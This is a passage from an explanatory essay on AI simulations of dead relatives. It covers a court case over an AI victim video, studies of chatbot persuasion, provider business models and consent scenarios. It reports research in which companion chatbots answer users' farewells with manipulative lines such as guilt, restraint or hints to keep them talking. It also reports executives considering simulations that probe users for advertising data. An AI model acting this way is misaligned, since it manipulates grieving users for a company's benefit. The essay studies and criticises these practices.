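Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours. He said the defence had received no advance notice that a victim impact statement would use AI, KVIA reported, but the defence did not object at the hearing.

Some experts saw little wrong with the video at first. Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who studies AI in legal cases, said in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) that she saw no major legal or ethical issues, partly because the audience was a judge, not a jury. She was assuming that a judge's training offers some protection against an emotional video, much as Lyon's shrewdness should have protected her.

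On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike recreation gave imagined statements undeserved authority. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), prosecutors and Pelkey's family replied that the video was clearly credited to his sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing. Prosecutors added that Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things.

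On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Because the defence had not objected at the time, the judges could intervene only for fundamental error, and they found that the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

The appeals judges compared the AI video with photographs from an earlier case, State v. Rose, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The Arizona Supreme Court had thought those photographs came close to being too prejudicial. The appeals judges wrote that the video went too far because it "does not reflect actual events" and presented what Pelkey's sister imagined as if it came from him. In their view, it "erases the interpretive distance" between a family's belief about what a man would have said and the man's own voice. They allowed the genuine footage, but the opening disclosure did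 not make the rest acceptable. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), a lawyer's note on the case, explains that the disclosure did not solve the problem of attribution, because the court still heard the sister's words as her brother's.

A simulated relative can remove that "interpretive distance". When a sister says that her brother would have forgiven his killer, a listener can ask how she knows, and whether she is being kind to her brother's memory. It is easier to forget those questions when a simulation with the brother's face says "I believe in forgiveness", even for someone who was told a minute earlier that it is a simulation.

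The judges acknowledged that the record did not show precisely how the video affected the sentence, but held that there was "no question it played a role", relying on Lang's praise. That is reasonable for a court, which has to decide whether a hearing was fair, not how much a video changed the sentence. Wales thinks that remark misrepresents Lang. She told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny points out that Lang refers to it several times in the ruling's excerpts.

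Wales also defends emotional persuasion itself. She told Gault that nobody leaves a cinema complaining that the film was too powerful, and that a family has about two hours to convey a 37-year life to a stranger. She compared the video to photography, which took years to become acceptable in American courts. The comparison works for the emotion, since a photograph of a child grieving at a grave can also be overwhelming. But the photograph records something that happened, whereas the person shown in the video never said those words.

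As of early October 2026, the new sentencing had no firm date. Lang is expected to conduct it, and Wales says she is prepared to read her brother's script aloud herself. That would be close to a controlled experiment, with the same judge, crime and words but no likeness. However, Lang has already seen the video, and three senior judges have told him that he gave it improper weight, so the new sentence may not show how much the video influenced him. He may impose ten and a half years again because he thought all along that Horcasitas deserved it, or nine to show the appeals court that he listened.

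### Lobbying and elections

Other families have used simulated victims to influence politicians and voters. Joaquin Oliver was one of 17 people killed in the 2018 high school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In 2024 his parents' organisation, Change the Ref, and another gun-control group launched The Shotline, a website that let people send members of Congress phone messages in the AI-generated voices of shooting victims, including Joaquin's. The next year the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an avatar of Joaquin. In Michigan Public's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive*, Joaquin's father, Manuel, describes the avatar as "just another advocacy tool".

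Pelkey's sister wrote the script for his video, so it contained only what she believed he would have said. But an avatar that answers an interviewer's questions can give an opinion that nobody in the family has considered, such as one on a law proposed years after the death.

Political parties have simulated their own dead leaders. Before Indonesia's 2024 elections, a senior member of the Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto, the country's authoritarian ruler until 1998, who died in 2008, encouraged people to vote for the party's candidates. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, an AI version of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who died in 2018, praised the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, the current chief minister. Stalin leads the party his father once led, so the simulated father was endorsing the leader of the party that controlled the simulation. Daniel Home received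 much the same endorsement, attributed to the dead Charles Lyon, who had never called him a son while alive.

These voters had a closer connection to the dead speaker than Lang did, but a weaker one than a mourner would. They had never met Karunanidhi, but many had listened to him for decades and had strong feelings about him, not all of them warm. We can't isolate the effect of one video from an election result any better than from a prison sentence. The Shotline could have been a useful test if its organisers had sent half the offices the same messages in the parents' own voices and compared the responses. But they were trying to change the law and had no reason to send half of Congress what they thought was the weaker version.

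### How far ordinary chatbots move people

Hang Lu and Haoran Chu's *Let the dead talk* (2023) examines how audiences respond to public-interest messages of this sort, in which a deepfake, a realistic synthetic video, shows a dead victim telling the story. The people watching did not know the victim. Such research tests whether a dead stranger can win an audience's sympathy, so it is informative about charities and road-safety campaigns. A widow already has feelings about her husband, and she might bring to his message a trust built up over their marriage, which a stranger's story can't supply.

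Chatbots have become very persuasive even without imitating a relative. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither the champions nor the canvassers were related to the people they were trying to persuade, so the result is little evidence of how AI would compare with a relative.

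The way a chatbot argues can greatly affect how much it persuades. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

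That is a reason to worry less about slow, quiet influence, such as a simulated mother who mentions now and then that she always wanted her children to keep the house. However, the people in the experiment already had views on the policy, and the chatbot was pushing against them. Helen, the daughter in the earlier example, didn't remember what her mother had wanted and had no view about it, so she could accept an invented wish without first having to change her mind.

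The 21 points also make it harder to estimate a simulated relative's influence. If a simulated father openly argues that his son should sell the car, and the son sells it, most of the effect may come from the argument rather than the father's voice.

### Warmth and personal details

A simulated relative is usually affectionate and knows a lot about the mourner, and both traits seem likely to make it more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested something similar with 407 people and an ordinary AI assistant.

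The participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering a flood barrier called StormShield. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Each participant decided whether to approve this risk budget and said how confident they were in the experts. They then chatted with an assistant, based on the language model GPT-5.4, that presented prewritten arguments against the experts' view. Afterwards they decided again whether to approve the budget.

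Every participant got the same arguments, but the researchers varied how the assistant presented them. The warm version praised the participant's question and used emojis. The personal version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and said so. The other participants got an assistant that was both warm and personal, or neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, measured by how far people's confidence in the experts shifted. Adding only warmth or only personal context made the assistant less persuasive. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. A simulated relative most resembles the version with both, so this evidence suggests that affection and knowledge of her son's job would not make a simulated mother more persuasive.

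There are good reasons not to extend this result to simulated relatives. The warmth consisted of greetings such as "Great question" and some emojis, from a machine that was new to the participants. A woman who knows her mother's voice would probably find "Great question" as jarring as the young man in Colorado found "champ". Telling people that an explanation is based on their background may also make them notice the sales technique. A simulation of a mother could bring up her daughter's dislike of driving at night without saying that it was using personal information.

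Yazan and colleagues also found that, in all four groups, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Neither warmth nor personal context made a detectable difference. The study had no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Even so, most people went against the experts on an unfamiliar subject, although the assistant had been told not to recommend a course of action. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI followed the assistant more, although they did not trust it more.

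Earlier findings on personalised messages conflict. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments on political persuasion in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. In a fourth, the researchers added a group that received no personalised answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant. A study of 77,000 people also found that personalisation did not help, although another found that a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans. The fourth experiment is a warning about simulated relatives, because almost all the evidence for their special power comes from cases with no comparison group.

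Character may also matter less than it seems. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect people's decisions, but it did affect what they thought of the chatbot and how they felt.

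In one odd exception, people tended to give more to the charity after talking to the pessimistic chatbots, even though these chatbots lowered their mood and struck them as less trustworthy and less competent. If this finding holds up, a provider could profit from a miserable simulation as well as from a comforting one. A message from a simulated husband who says he is frightened and alone might bring in money even if his widow liked the conversation less. Christi Angel eventually went back to the simulation after reading on her screen that Cameroun was scared and in hell.

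The study divided 360 people among eight chatbots, about 45 for each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of personality. Genç and colleagues also report that people who trusted the chatbot more, or thought it more competent, were more likely to donate. That fits the idea that trust makes people easier to persuade, but generous people may also be more trusting. An earlier study they cite found higher donation rates for chatbots that people perceived as human. This suggests that who seems to be speaking can matter even if the speaker's mood doesn't, though that study has a similar weakness.

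### Is a dead mother's advice different?

There is a decent case from these figures that a simulated relative is little more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot, and perhaps no more. Chatbots with no name or history out-argue debate champions. In the Harborview experiment, affection and personal knowledge, the obvious things a simulated relative adds, did not improve on the plain assistant. There may not be much room for improvement either, because if an unnamed chatbot persuades 70 people in 100, a perfect imitation of their mothers can persuade at most 30 more. On this view, regulators should worry about persuasive AI in general, and a widow talking to her simulated husband is at roughly the same risk as her neighbour talking to ChatGPT.

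These results are compatible with the view that simulated dead relatives have unusual influence, because none of the experiments gave the chatbot the identity of someone the participant had loved. Trust predicted persuasion in the Harborview experiment, but warmth and personal context did not work by increasing trust. Emojis may be a poor way to create trust, whereas a simulated mother could inherit forty years of it, so a friendly stranger's lack of influence does not show that she would have none.

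The experiments also used subjects on which a relative has no special authority, such as StormShield. A mourner often asks a simulated relative about matters on which the real person was the only authority, such as whether she forgave him, what she wanted done with the house or whether she was proud. If an unnamed chatbot said, "Your mother forgave you," most people would ask how it could know. They might believe the same sentence in her voice, as the 24-year-old in China half believed it about her grandmother. On these questions an ordinary chatbot could have almost no influence, so nearly all of the simulated relative's influence would be leverage.

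Lang's remarks fit this pattern, even though he was a stranger to Pelkey. He could work out a sentence without the likeness, but he couldn't independently check whether Pelkey would have forgiven his killer, and on that point he believed the likeness. So a simulated relative probably has little influence when it argues about something that can be checked, such as a mortgage or a medicine, and more when it reports what the dead person felt or wanted. The numbers support the first part of that prediction fairly well, but the evidence for the second part comes from one judge and some interviews.

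An experiment could test both halves by giving mourners messages about practical matters and about the dead person's wishes, either from the simulated relative or from an unnamed chatbot that had read the same letters. For an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point leverage in the earlier example, where 30 in 100 mourners follow the advice instead of 20, the experiment would need about 290 mourners in each group. Detecting a five-point difference with the same probability would take nearly 1,100 per group.

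A university would struggle to recruit so many recently bereaved people who all wanted a simulation, and its ethics committee might well object to having a simulated dead mother give test advice. A provider with a few thousand subscribers could run the experiment in a week by sending half of them a renewal offer from "Mum" and the other half the same offer from the company, then comparing how many in each group paid.

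## Making money from a simulated relative

How a provider earns its money partly determines whether it would make a renewal offer in a dead mother's voice. Most providers charge a subscription or bill by the minute, according to The Week. Project December charges upfront. HereAfter, which answered a family's questions by playing the dead person's recordings, charged $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or a one-time fee of $199.99. You, Only Virtual lets people type to a simulation for free but charges for voice calls, according to NDTV's *AI Replicas Of The Dead Are Reshaping How People Deal With Loss*.

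A company that bills by the minute earns more the longer a mourner talks, but one that charges $10 upfront for a fixed amount of conversation does not. A subscription brings in the same amount whether she talks every night or never, so the company mainly needs her to stay subscribed. A free service has to persuade her to upgrade. If her simulated mother typed "I wish you could hear my voice", the message would be a sales pitch for a paid voice feature.

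Companies can make a lot of money from people's attachment to chatbots. Figueroa (2026), writing about advertising in companion chatbots, mentions a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend. Firms that specialise in simulating the dead have had less success. *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* ("'Reviving' family members with AI doesn't seem to be a good business"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, reports that HereAfter announced its closure in July 2026 and told customers to email for their recordings, though they could not keep the software that answered their questions.

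StoryFile lets people question a video of someone who recorded the answers in advance. It had raised $9.5 million, but when it filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2024, it listed assets of at most $500,000 and debts of at least $1 million. In 2026 it was still selling to families, museums and broadcasters. Eternos, founded to preserve people for their relatives, renamed itself Uare.ai and raised $10.3 million in November 2025. It now markets itself mainly to living professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI version of themselves, and charges them $199.99 a month.

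### What executives have said about advertising

If subscriptions don't cover the costs, advertising is the obvious alternative. Alex Quinn, who runs StoryFile's parent company, Authentic Interactions, told NPR in August 2025 that he disliked the idea of a simulated relative reading out advertisements. "Why the hell would I want my grandma to say anything that's not authentic?" he asked in the report, which Michigan Public carried.

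But Quinn was "absolutely interested" in other ways to make the avatars suit advertisers, such as interrupting conversations with commercial breaks or having the avatars find out what their users like. "We can instruct those avatars to actually probe for information," he said, and suggested asking users about a favourite athlete or which jerseys might interest them.

The questions depend more than a commercial break does on who seems to be asking, though they may sound milder. A mourner can see that a commercial break is advertising. If her simulated father asks which team she supports, she will probably take it as something he would ask, and answer without realising that the company can sell her answer. StoryFile's post *New York Times*, about a newspaper feature, contrasts the company's recordings of real answers with generative "ghost" avatars that can fabricate a persona. The plan fits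 those recordings badly, because a man who recorded his life story before he died is unlikely to have included questions about jerseys.

Justin Harrison of You, Only Virtual has considered adding advertisements to the service. SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* quotes from his February 2026 interview with The Atlantic. He was considering showing non-paying users a short advertisement before each conversation, and also "integrating a marketing system into the interactions directly", so that the simulation itself would include targeted advertisements in what it said. Researchers at Cambridge had already imagined a similar case, in which a simulated grandmother advertises food delivery.

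Both executives were describing possibilities. SevenPonds also reports Quinn as saying that several companies were already testing such uses internally, but in NPR's report that remark was about interactive endorsements by AI versions of living celebrities, so it is not evidence that anyone has tested advertisements spoken by dead relatives. Meta has patented a way to simulate a dead person's social media activity but said it had no plans to go ahead.

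| Company | What it has sold | What its executives have considered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter | Monthly plans, or $199.99 once | | Announced its closure in July |
| StoryFile | Interactive video interviews | Commercial breaks, and avatars that ask about users' tastes | Still trading, with museum and media customers |
| You, Only Virtual | Voice calls (text is free) | Advertisements before and during conversations | A few thousand users |
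| Eternos, now Uare.ai | AI versions of people, first for their families | AI versions that earn money for living professionals, which it now sells | Newly funded |

Mourners who make their own simulations on general-purpose services may see advertisements sooner. *OpenAI to test ads during ChatGPT image generation in US this month* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to show advertisements in October while ChatGPT draws a picture. A woman who asks ChatGPT for an image of her late father at her wedding could see an advertisement while she waits, though it would not be presented as his recommendation. Mozilla's *Replika*, an undated privacy review, found that Replika's policy let the company share some personal information, but not conversations, for targeted advertising unless users opted out.

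Specialist firms are still too small to earn much from ordinary advertising. Suppose 5,000 people each see one advertisement a day, and advertisers pay $20 per thousand views. The company would make $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. If 250 of those people instead paid $15 a month, it would make $45,000 a year. Advertisers might pay far more for a recommendation in a dead mother's voice, but only if they found that it sold more than an ordinary advertisement. The difference in price would then roughly measure how much influence the simulated mother has over her family.

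### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Under most of these business models, the provider gains if the mourner keeps using the service. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what chatbots do when people try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three services, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to signal that they are about to leave.

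The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

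That makes 374 manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the share across all six apps is 31%. De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells", although software wrote the user's side. The apps themselves produced the replies after only a few messages, so users don't need a long relationship with a companion to receive a manipulative reply. They leave open whether developers wrote this behaviour into the apps or the models learned it in training.

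In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and people could leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it. (The neutral reply in that experiment was "Okay. That's all for now.")

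| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of the 374 replies | Average time people stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A polite farewell | | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinting at something more | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
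| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Not tested | 3.2% | | |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five lines kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 after a polite farewell to 3.6 after the hint. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone replies to a polite farewell. The most effective line gained Jessie less than a minute and a half of extra conversation.

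Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and some of the other lines made people angry, so they wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not keep people there. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many were polite, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

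In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked both after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, with no detectable difference in its effect.

The risk to the company depended on the tactic. Restraint and neglect made people much keener to stop using the app and to warn others about it. On a 100-point scale of whether the company deserved to be sued, the neutral reply scored 17, neglect 31 and restraint 37. But the hint, which kept people longest, did no worse than the neutral reply on any of these measures. A company that chose its chatbot's replies purely by these results would make people curious instead of begging them to stay. However, the ratings came from people imagining an app, and the researchers did not observe any real cancellations.

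### If the plea came from a dead relative

Jessie was an invented character whom people had known for 15 minutes. Scientific American reports that some people use Replika and Character.ai to simulate the dead, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test such simulations or audit any company that specializes in them.

Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed with Jessie. The researchers had suspected it might not, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are already close to. A simulated mother would start with that closeness. Suppose a daughter types that she is going to bed, and the simulation replies, "You're leaving already?" Her mother used to say the same thing when her daughter got up to go after a short visit. The daughter remembers the visits she cut short and can no longer make up for. Staying another ten minutes feels like doing it properly this time, but it doesn't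 change those visits, so the same reply can work again the next night.

The hint could be even stronger. People stayed to find out what Jessie had to say, although Jessie knew nothing of importance to them. A son whose father died without ever praising him might stay much longer if the simulated father had one more thing to tell him, because nobody else could tell him whether his father was proud. (The simulation couldn't either, but it could write the sentence.)

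There are also good reasons to think a plea would fail. Jessie's users didn't know her beforehand, so a plea couldn't strike them as out of character. But a daughter whose mother always ended phone calls with "Off you go, then" would notice at once if the simulation begged, as the young man in Colorado did when his simulated stepfather called him "champ". She might also be far angrier than Jessie's users were, because the company would be using her mother to keep her online. And "Please don't leave, I need you" may be close to what her mother said in hospital, which could hurt so much that she closes the app for good.

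Even a perfect likeness of a dead mother might not help a company keep her children talking to it. If she used guilt to keep them at the table, they have had decades of practice at leaving despite it.

A simulated relative that openly begged mourners to stay would probably drive away more of them than it kept, while a gentle hint in the relative's voice could keep many of them. This prediction applies results about a stranger to a loved one, and the few known examples of simulated relatives don't test it. Joshua Barbeau's simulation told him to do what he wanted and that it would wait, and Anthony's simulated cousin said there was wisdom in letting him go.

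### Fraud in a relative's voice

Criminals already use cloned voices to take money from families. Typically, a caller who sounds like a grandson says that he is under arrest or has had an accident and needs money at once. Spitale and Germani note that these scams usually copy living people. Citing the bioethicist Craig Klugman, they add that one can't rule out similar tactics involving the dead, but they name no actual case.

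The usual scam, in which a caller poses as a grandson who needs bail, wouldn't work on someone who knows the grandson is dead. A swindler would have to find someone who doesn't know about the death or someone who already talks to a simulation. Some of Super Brain's customers reportedly use replicas to hide a death from an elderly relative, and anyone who took over those calls could tell the usual story about an emergency. To deceive a mourner who already talks to a simulation, the swindler would need to get into her account, and could then ask for money in the voice she talks to every evening.

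A dead person's voice is often easy to get. Doug Adams cloned his mother's voice from TikTok videos she had made for more than 30,000 followers, any of whom could have done the same.

The medium Amanda Hawks used purported messages from John Thompson's dead wives to get him to leave her everything. A voice clone would have made the messages more lifelike, but Thompson was evidently persuaded without one.

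Klugman has also imagined a sales method close to fraud, in which a company simulates someone's late grandfather without asking, then tells the family that he is ready to talk for $9.99 a month. Klugman compares this to an amusement park that photographs people on a ride and tries to sell them the picture at the exit.

### What holds providers back

Quinn worries about his company's reputation. He said a grandmother who advertised things would "really turn me off as a consumer". Camille Chiang of NEX, an AI marketing company that makes avatars of living athletes, told NPR that using dead people was ethically "not sound at all". James Hutson, an AI researcher at Lindenwood University, expects this reluctance to fade. He points out that a digitally altered Fred Astaire advertised vacuum cleaners in the 1990s, and that people now put up with commercials on streaming services they pay for. But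 Astaire was a film star whom most viewers had never met, and a widow may find it harder to get used to hearing her husband sell things.

Other businesses can also put pressure on a provider. OpenAI temporarily cut off Project December's access to its GPT-3 model because of concerns about bots that imitate real people without consent. This did not stop the site for long, because it later used its own models. You, Only Virtual approached funeral homes when it launched, but they were not eager to offer simulations to their customers. Walker Posey, a spokesman for America's National Funeral Directors Association, says in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* that his profession is slow to change, "and maybe for good reason". A firm that hopes to win over funeral directors has a strong reason to avoid news reports that its simulation of a dead mother begged for a subscription.

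Cancellations are a weaker protection. A provider has a reason to avoid crude pressure because angry customers may leave. But Anthony is thinking of leaving because he feels he has outgrown the chatbot, and a subscription provider loses just as much revenue when a customer leaves because he has recovered as when he leaves because he is offended.

Relatives who object are often not customers. When fans in China made an AI avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang, his parents said it "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked them. After Eugenia Kuyda made her simulation of Roman, four of his friends told her they were uneasy about it and refused to use it, but his mother found it comforting and defended it. If a provider faced a similar disagreement within a family, it would have a financial reason to side with whoever was paying.

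A company that is about to close also has less reason to protect its reputation. Melissa Lunardini, chief clinical officer of the grief-support service Help Texts, wonders what would happen to users' data if a provider shut down or restructured. HereAfter at least offered to return its customers' recordings. If a bankrupt provider sold its records instead, the buyer could get several thousand customers' names, copies of the voices they miss, and months of conversations about their regrets.

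## Whose consent counts: three scenarios from Cambridge

The dead people whose voices a bankrupt provider sold might never have heard of it, unlike the customers who signed up for its service. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, the Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) invented three services to work out whose permission a simulated relative needs. They distinguish the data donor, whose messages and recordings go into the simulation, from the data recipient, who has that material after the death, and the "service interactant", who talks to the simulation. A mourner who makes her own simulation is both recipient and interactant. The scenarios are fictional, so they can't show how often anything happens, but a company could already have built and legally sold each service.

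### Laura recommends a takeaway

Bianca is 35 and lives abroad. Her grandmother, Laura, died seven years ago, and until then they often called each other and exchanged voice messages. Bianca no longer grieves, but she misses Laura. She sees an advertisement for MaNana, an app that simulates grandmothers. She can't afford the €50 monthly fee, so she accepts the free version, which occasionally puts advertisements into what the simulation writes and says. The simulation reproduces Laura's accent and even her typing errors. After the advertisement-free trial ends, Bianca calls the simulation while making carbonara from Laura's recipe, and it advises her to order carbonara from a delivery company instead.

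Laura agreed to none of this, because she died before most people had heard of such services. Bianca agreed to the advertisements before she had heard one in Laura's voice. The company and its advertisers gain influence over Bianca, but in the story they use it badly. The simulation suggests a takeaway, which Laura would never have done, so Bianca starts to see it as a corporate puppet and no longer enjoys it. A cleverer advertiser would have had "Laura" recommend a brand of bacon, and Bianca might have bought it without feeling that she had disrespected her grandmother's memory.

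When Bianca wants to say goodbye, she finds she can delete her own account but not the simulation of Laura. The company keeps the simulation even after Bianca, the only person who used it, has left.

### Anna's messages for her son

Anna has a rare illness and an eight-year-old son, Sam. She and her husband, John, choose Paren't, an app for bereaved children. Before she dies, Anna uploads messages, photographs and recordings, talks to the simulation and adjusts its answers. After the funeral, John tells Sam that his mother has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he wants.

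The simulation seems to help. But when Sam speaks of his mother in the past tense, it corrects him: "Mom will always be there for you." Later it says they will soon meet in person. John doesn't notice that Sam is confused.

Anna agreed to the simulation about as thoroughly as anyone could, but she wanted to comfort her son, and she is unlikely to have agreed to his being told she was coming back. Sam is too young to agree, so John decided for him, as parents must. But John was about to lose his wife and would have found it hard to refuse her. He now controls a voice that Sam trusts, and if he remarried, he could have it praise the stepmother. In the story, though, the most important influence on Sam comes from sentences that neither parent chose.

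Adults like Anthony, who talks to his simulated cousin, can say that they are talking to a character. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska doubt that a child could. They cite Sherry Turkle, who has watched children with electronic toys for more than thirty years and found that they treat the toys as "alive enough" to befriend. Findings about toys may not apply to a simulated mother, and nobody knows how a simulated parent would affect a grieving child. When an interviewer for Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?* asked which scenario was the most dystopian, Nowaczyk-Basińska chose the one involving a child.

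### Henry's twenty-year subscription

Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a simulation of himself with a service called Stay. He hopes his grandchildren will get to know him through it, and he names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users without asking them.

A few days after the funeral, both receive an email inviting them to talk to their father. Simon wants to grieve in his own way and ignores it. He then gets a stream of reminders, some of them written by the simulation. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, but after a while they exhaust her. She feels guilty about stopping because she knows her father wanted this. After talking to a therapist and to Simon, she asks the company to switch the simulation off. The company refuses, because Henry paid for twenty years in advance and switching it off would break its contract with him. (The story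 leaves out Henry's executors, who would normally take over his contracts and might be able to cancel this one.)

Henry consented to everything and Simon to nothing, while Rebecca consented to something she later wanted to end. Henry's influence over Rebecca hardly depends on what his simulation tells her. Unlike the people who stayed to chat with Jessie, she keeps talking to it out of guilt towards her real father.

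### Can anyone wrong Laura?

Bianca has a complaint against MaNana whatever one thinks about the dead. Whether Laura has one too depends on an older philosophical question. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, sets out the argument that the philosopher George Pitcher made in 1984:

1. Living people have interests in what happens after their deaths. A man may care a great deal about being buried and not cremated.
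2. An event harms someone if it goes against one of their more important interests or desires.
3. People can suffer a harm without knowing about it. If a man's son dies far away, that is a misfortune for the father at once, before the news arrives. Thomas Nagel and Joel Feinberg had already argued that harm does not require awareness.
4. The victim of a harm done after death is the person who was once alive, not the corpse.
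5. So an event after someone's death can harm the person who died.

The first step needs care in Laura's case, because she can't have had wishes about an app she had never heard of. But she may well have cared about her cooking and about being honest with her granddaughter. If so, an advertisement for takeaway carbonara in her voice goes against interests she had. If she would have found the advertisement hilarious, Pitcher's argument gives little basis for a complaint on her behalf.

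The obvious objection is that Laura no longer exists when Bianca uploads the messages, so the upload cannot make her worse off. If the harm instead falls on Laura while she was alive, the upload has to affect her seven years in the past. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares this to reaching back in time to hit one's great-grandfather on the nose.

Pitcher replied that a later event can make an earlier description true without causing anything earlier. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, he argued that if the world blew up under the next president, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. By the same reasoning, it was true during Laura's life that a company would one day use her voice to sell food, and that was her misfortune.

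Hauskeller objects that if this was already true in Laura's lifetime, the future must have been fixed. He also thinks that Pitcher's account would leave every life permanently unfinished. A philosopher's life would become a failure if his masterpiece burned after his death, a success if somebody found a copy two hundred years later, and a failure again if people forgot him. Pitcher has decent answers to both points. Many philosophers think that a statement about the future can be true without anything forcing it to come true. And the dead philosopher's life need not keep changing, since later generations may just learn more about how it went.

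Feinberg at first replied that some interests, such as the interest in a good name, outlive the person who had them. It is hard to say whose interests they are once that person is dead, and he later adopted Pitcher's view.

Hauskeller himself thinks we can wrong the dead without harming them. We can't kick a dead friend, but we can break a promise to her, slander her or remember her, because none of these requires anything to happen to her. This is probably enough for an ethics of consent. If Bianca had promised Laura never to give her messages to a company, uploading them would break the promise, whatever the truth about time and harm. A company that attributes invented recommendations to Laura misrepresents her even if nobody promised her anything.

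The article in Philosophy Now goes further and argues that we have no duties to the dead. If that is right, objections to a simulated relative must be based on how it affects the living.

### What a yes covers

Suppose Laura had told Bianca, "Of course you can turn me into a chatbot." Bianca would then have permission to make one, but that permission would not cover using it to persuade Laura's family, whether by recommending delivery companies, taking sides in a family quarrel or telling Bianca whom to marry. Similarly, a woman who leaves her letters to her son has not given him permission to forge new ones.

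Laura might have wanted her simulation to do some persuading, since many grandmothers would be glad to go on nagging about doctors' appointments. But permission for that would not settle who writes the words. Even if Ruth's husband, in the earlier example, had agreed to a simulation that would comfort her, Peter's hidden line about the house would have abused his father's permission as well as his mother's trust.

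Even a simulation with full consent can misrepresent the dead. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) gives the example of a therapist who leaves out an abusive parent's hostile language to help a patient forgive. The paper defends such changes by noting that actors also take liberties with the historical figures they play. That is reasonable for a therapy session, which has a purpose and an end. The comparison is weaker when bereaved people ask a simulation for advice, such as whether to sell the house, because audiences don't normally ask actors for such advice.

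A person also consents at one point in time, but the simulation keeps changing afterwards. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) traces this problem through four real cases.

| Person simulated | What the person agreed to | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| John Vlahos, by his son James | About twelve hour-long interviews, which supplied much of the "Dadbot's" material | Who could inherit, change or end it |
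| Michael Bommer, with the company Eternos | Recording 300 phrases for a voice clone, and answering questions about his life | What later models would say in his voice |
| Jessica Pereira, by Joshua Barbeau | Nothing on record | Whether she would have accepted any of it |
| Qiao Renliang, by strangers | Nothing on record | Whether every copy came down after his father objected |

Bommer, who had terminal cancer, welcomed the project. His wife was unsure whether she would use the simulation after his death. A German newspaper reported that it would belong to her and that she could decide whether to delete it, which gives her more control than Rebecca had. But Eternos has since changed its business, which Bommer could hardly have anticipated when he gave his permission.

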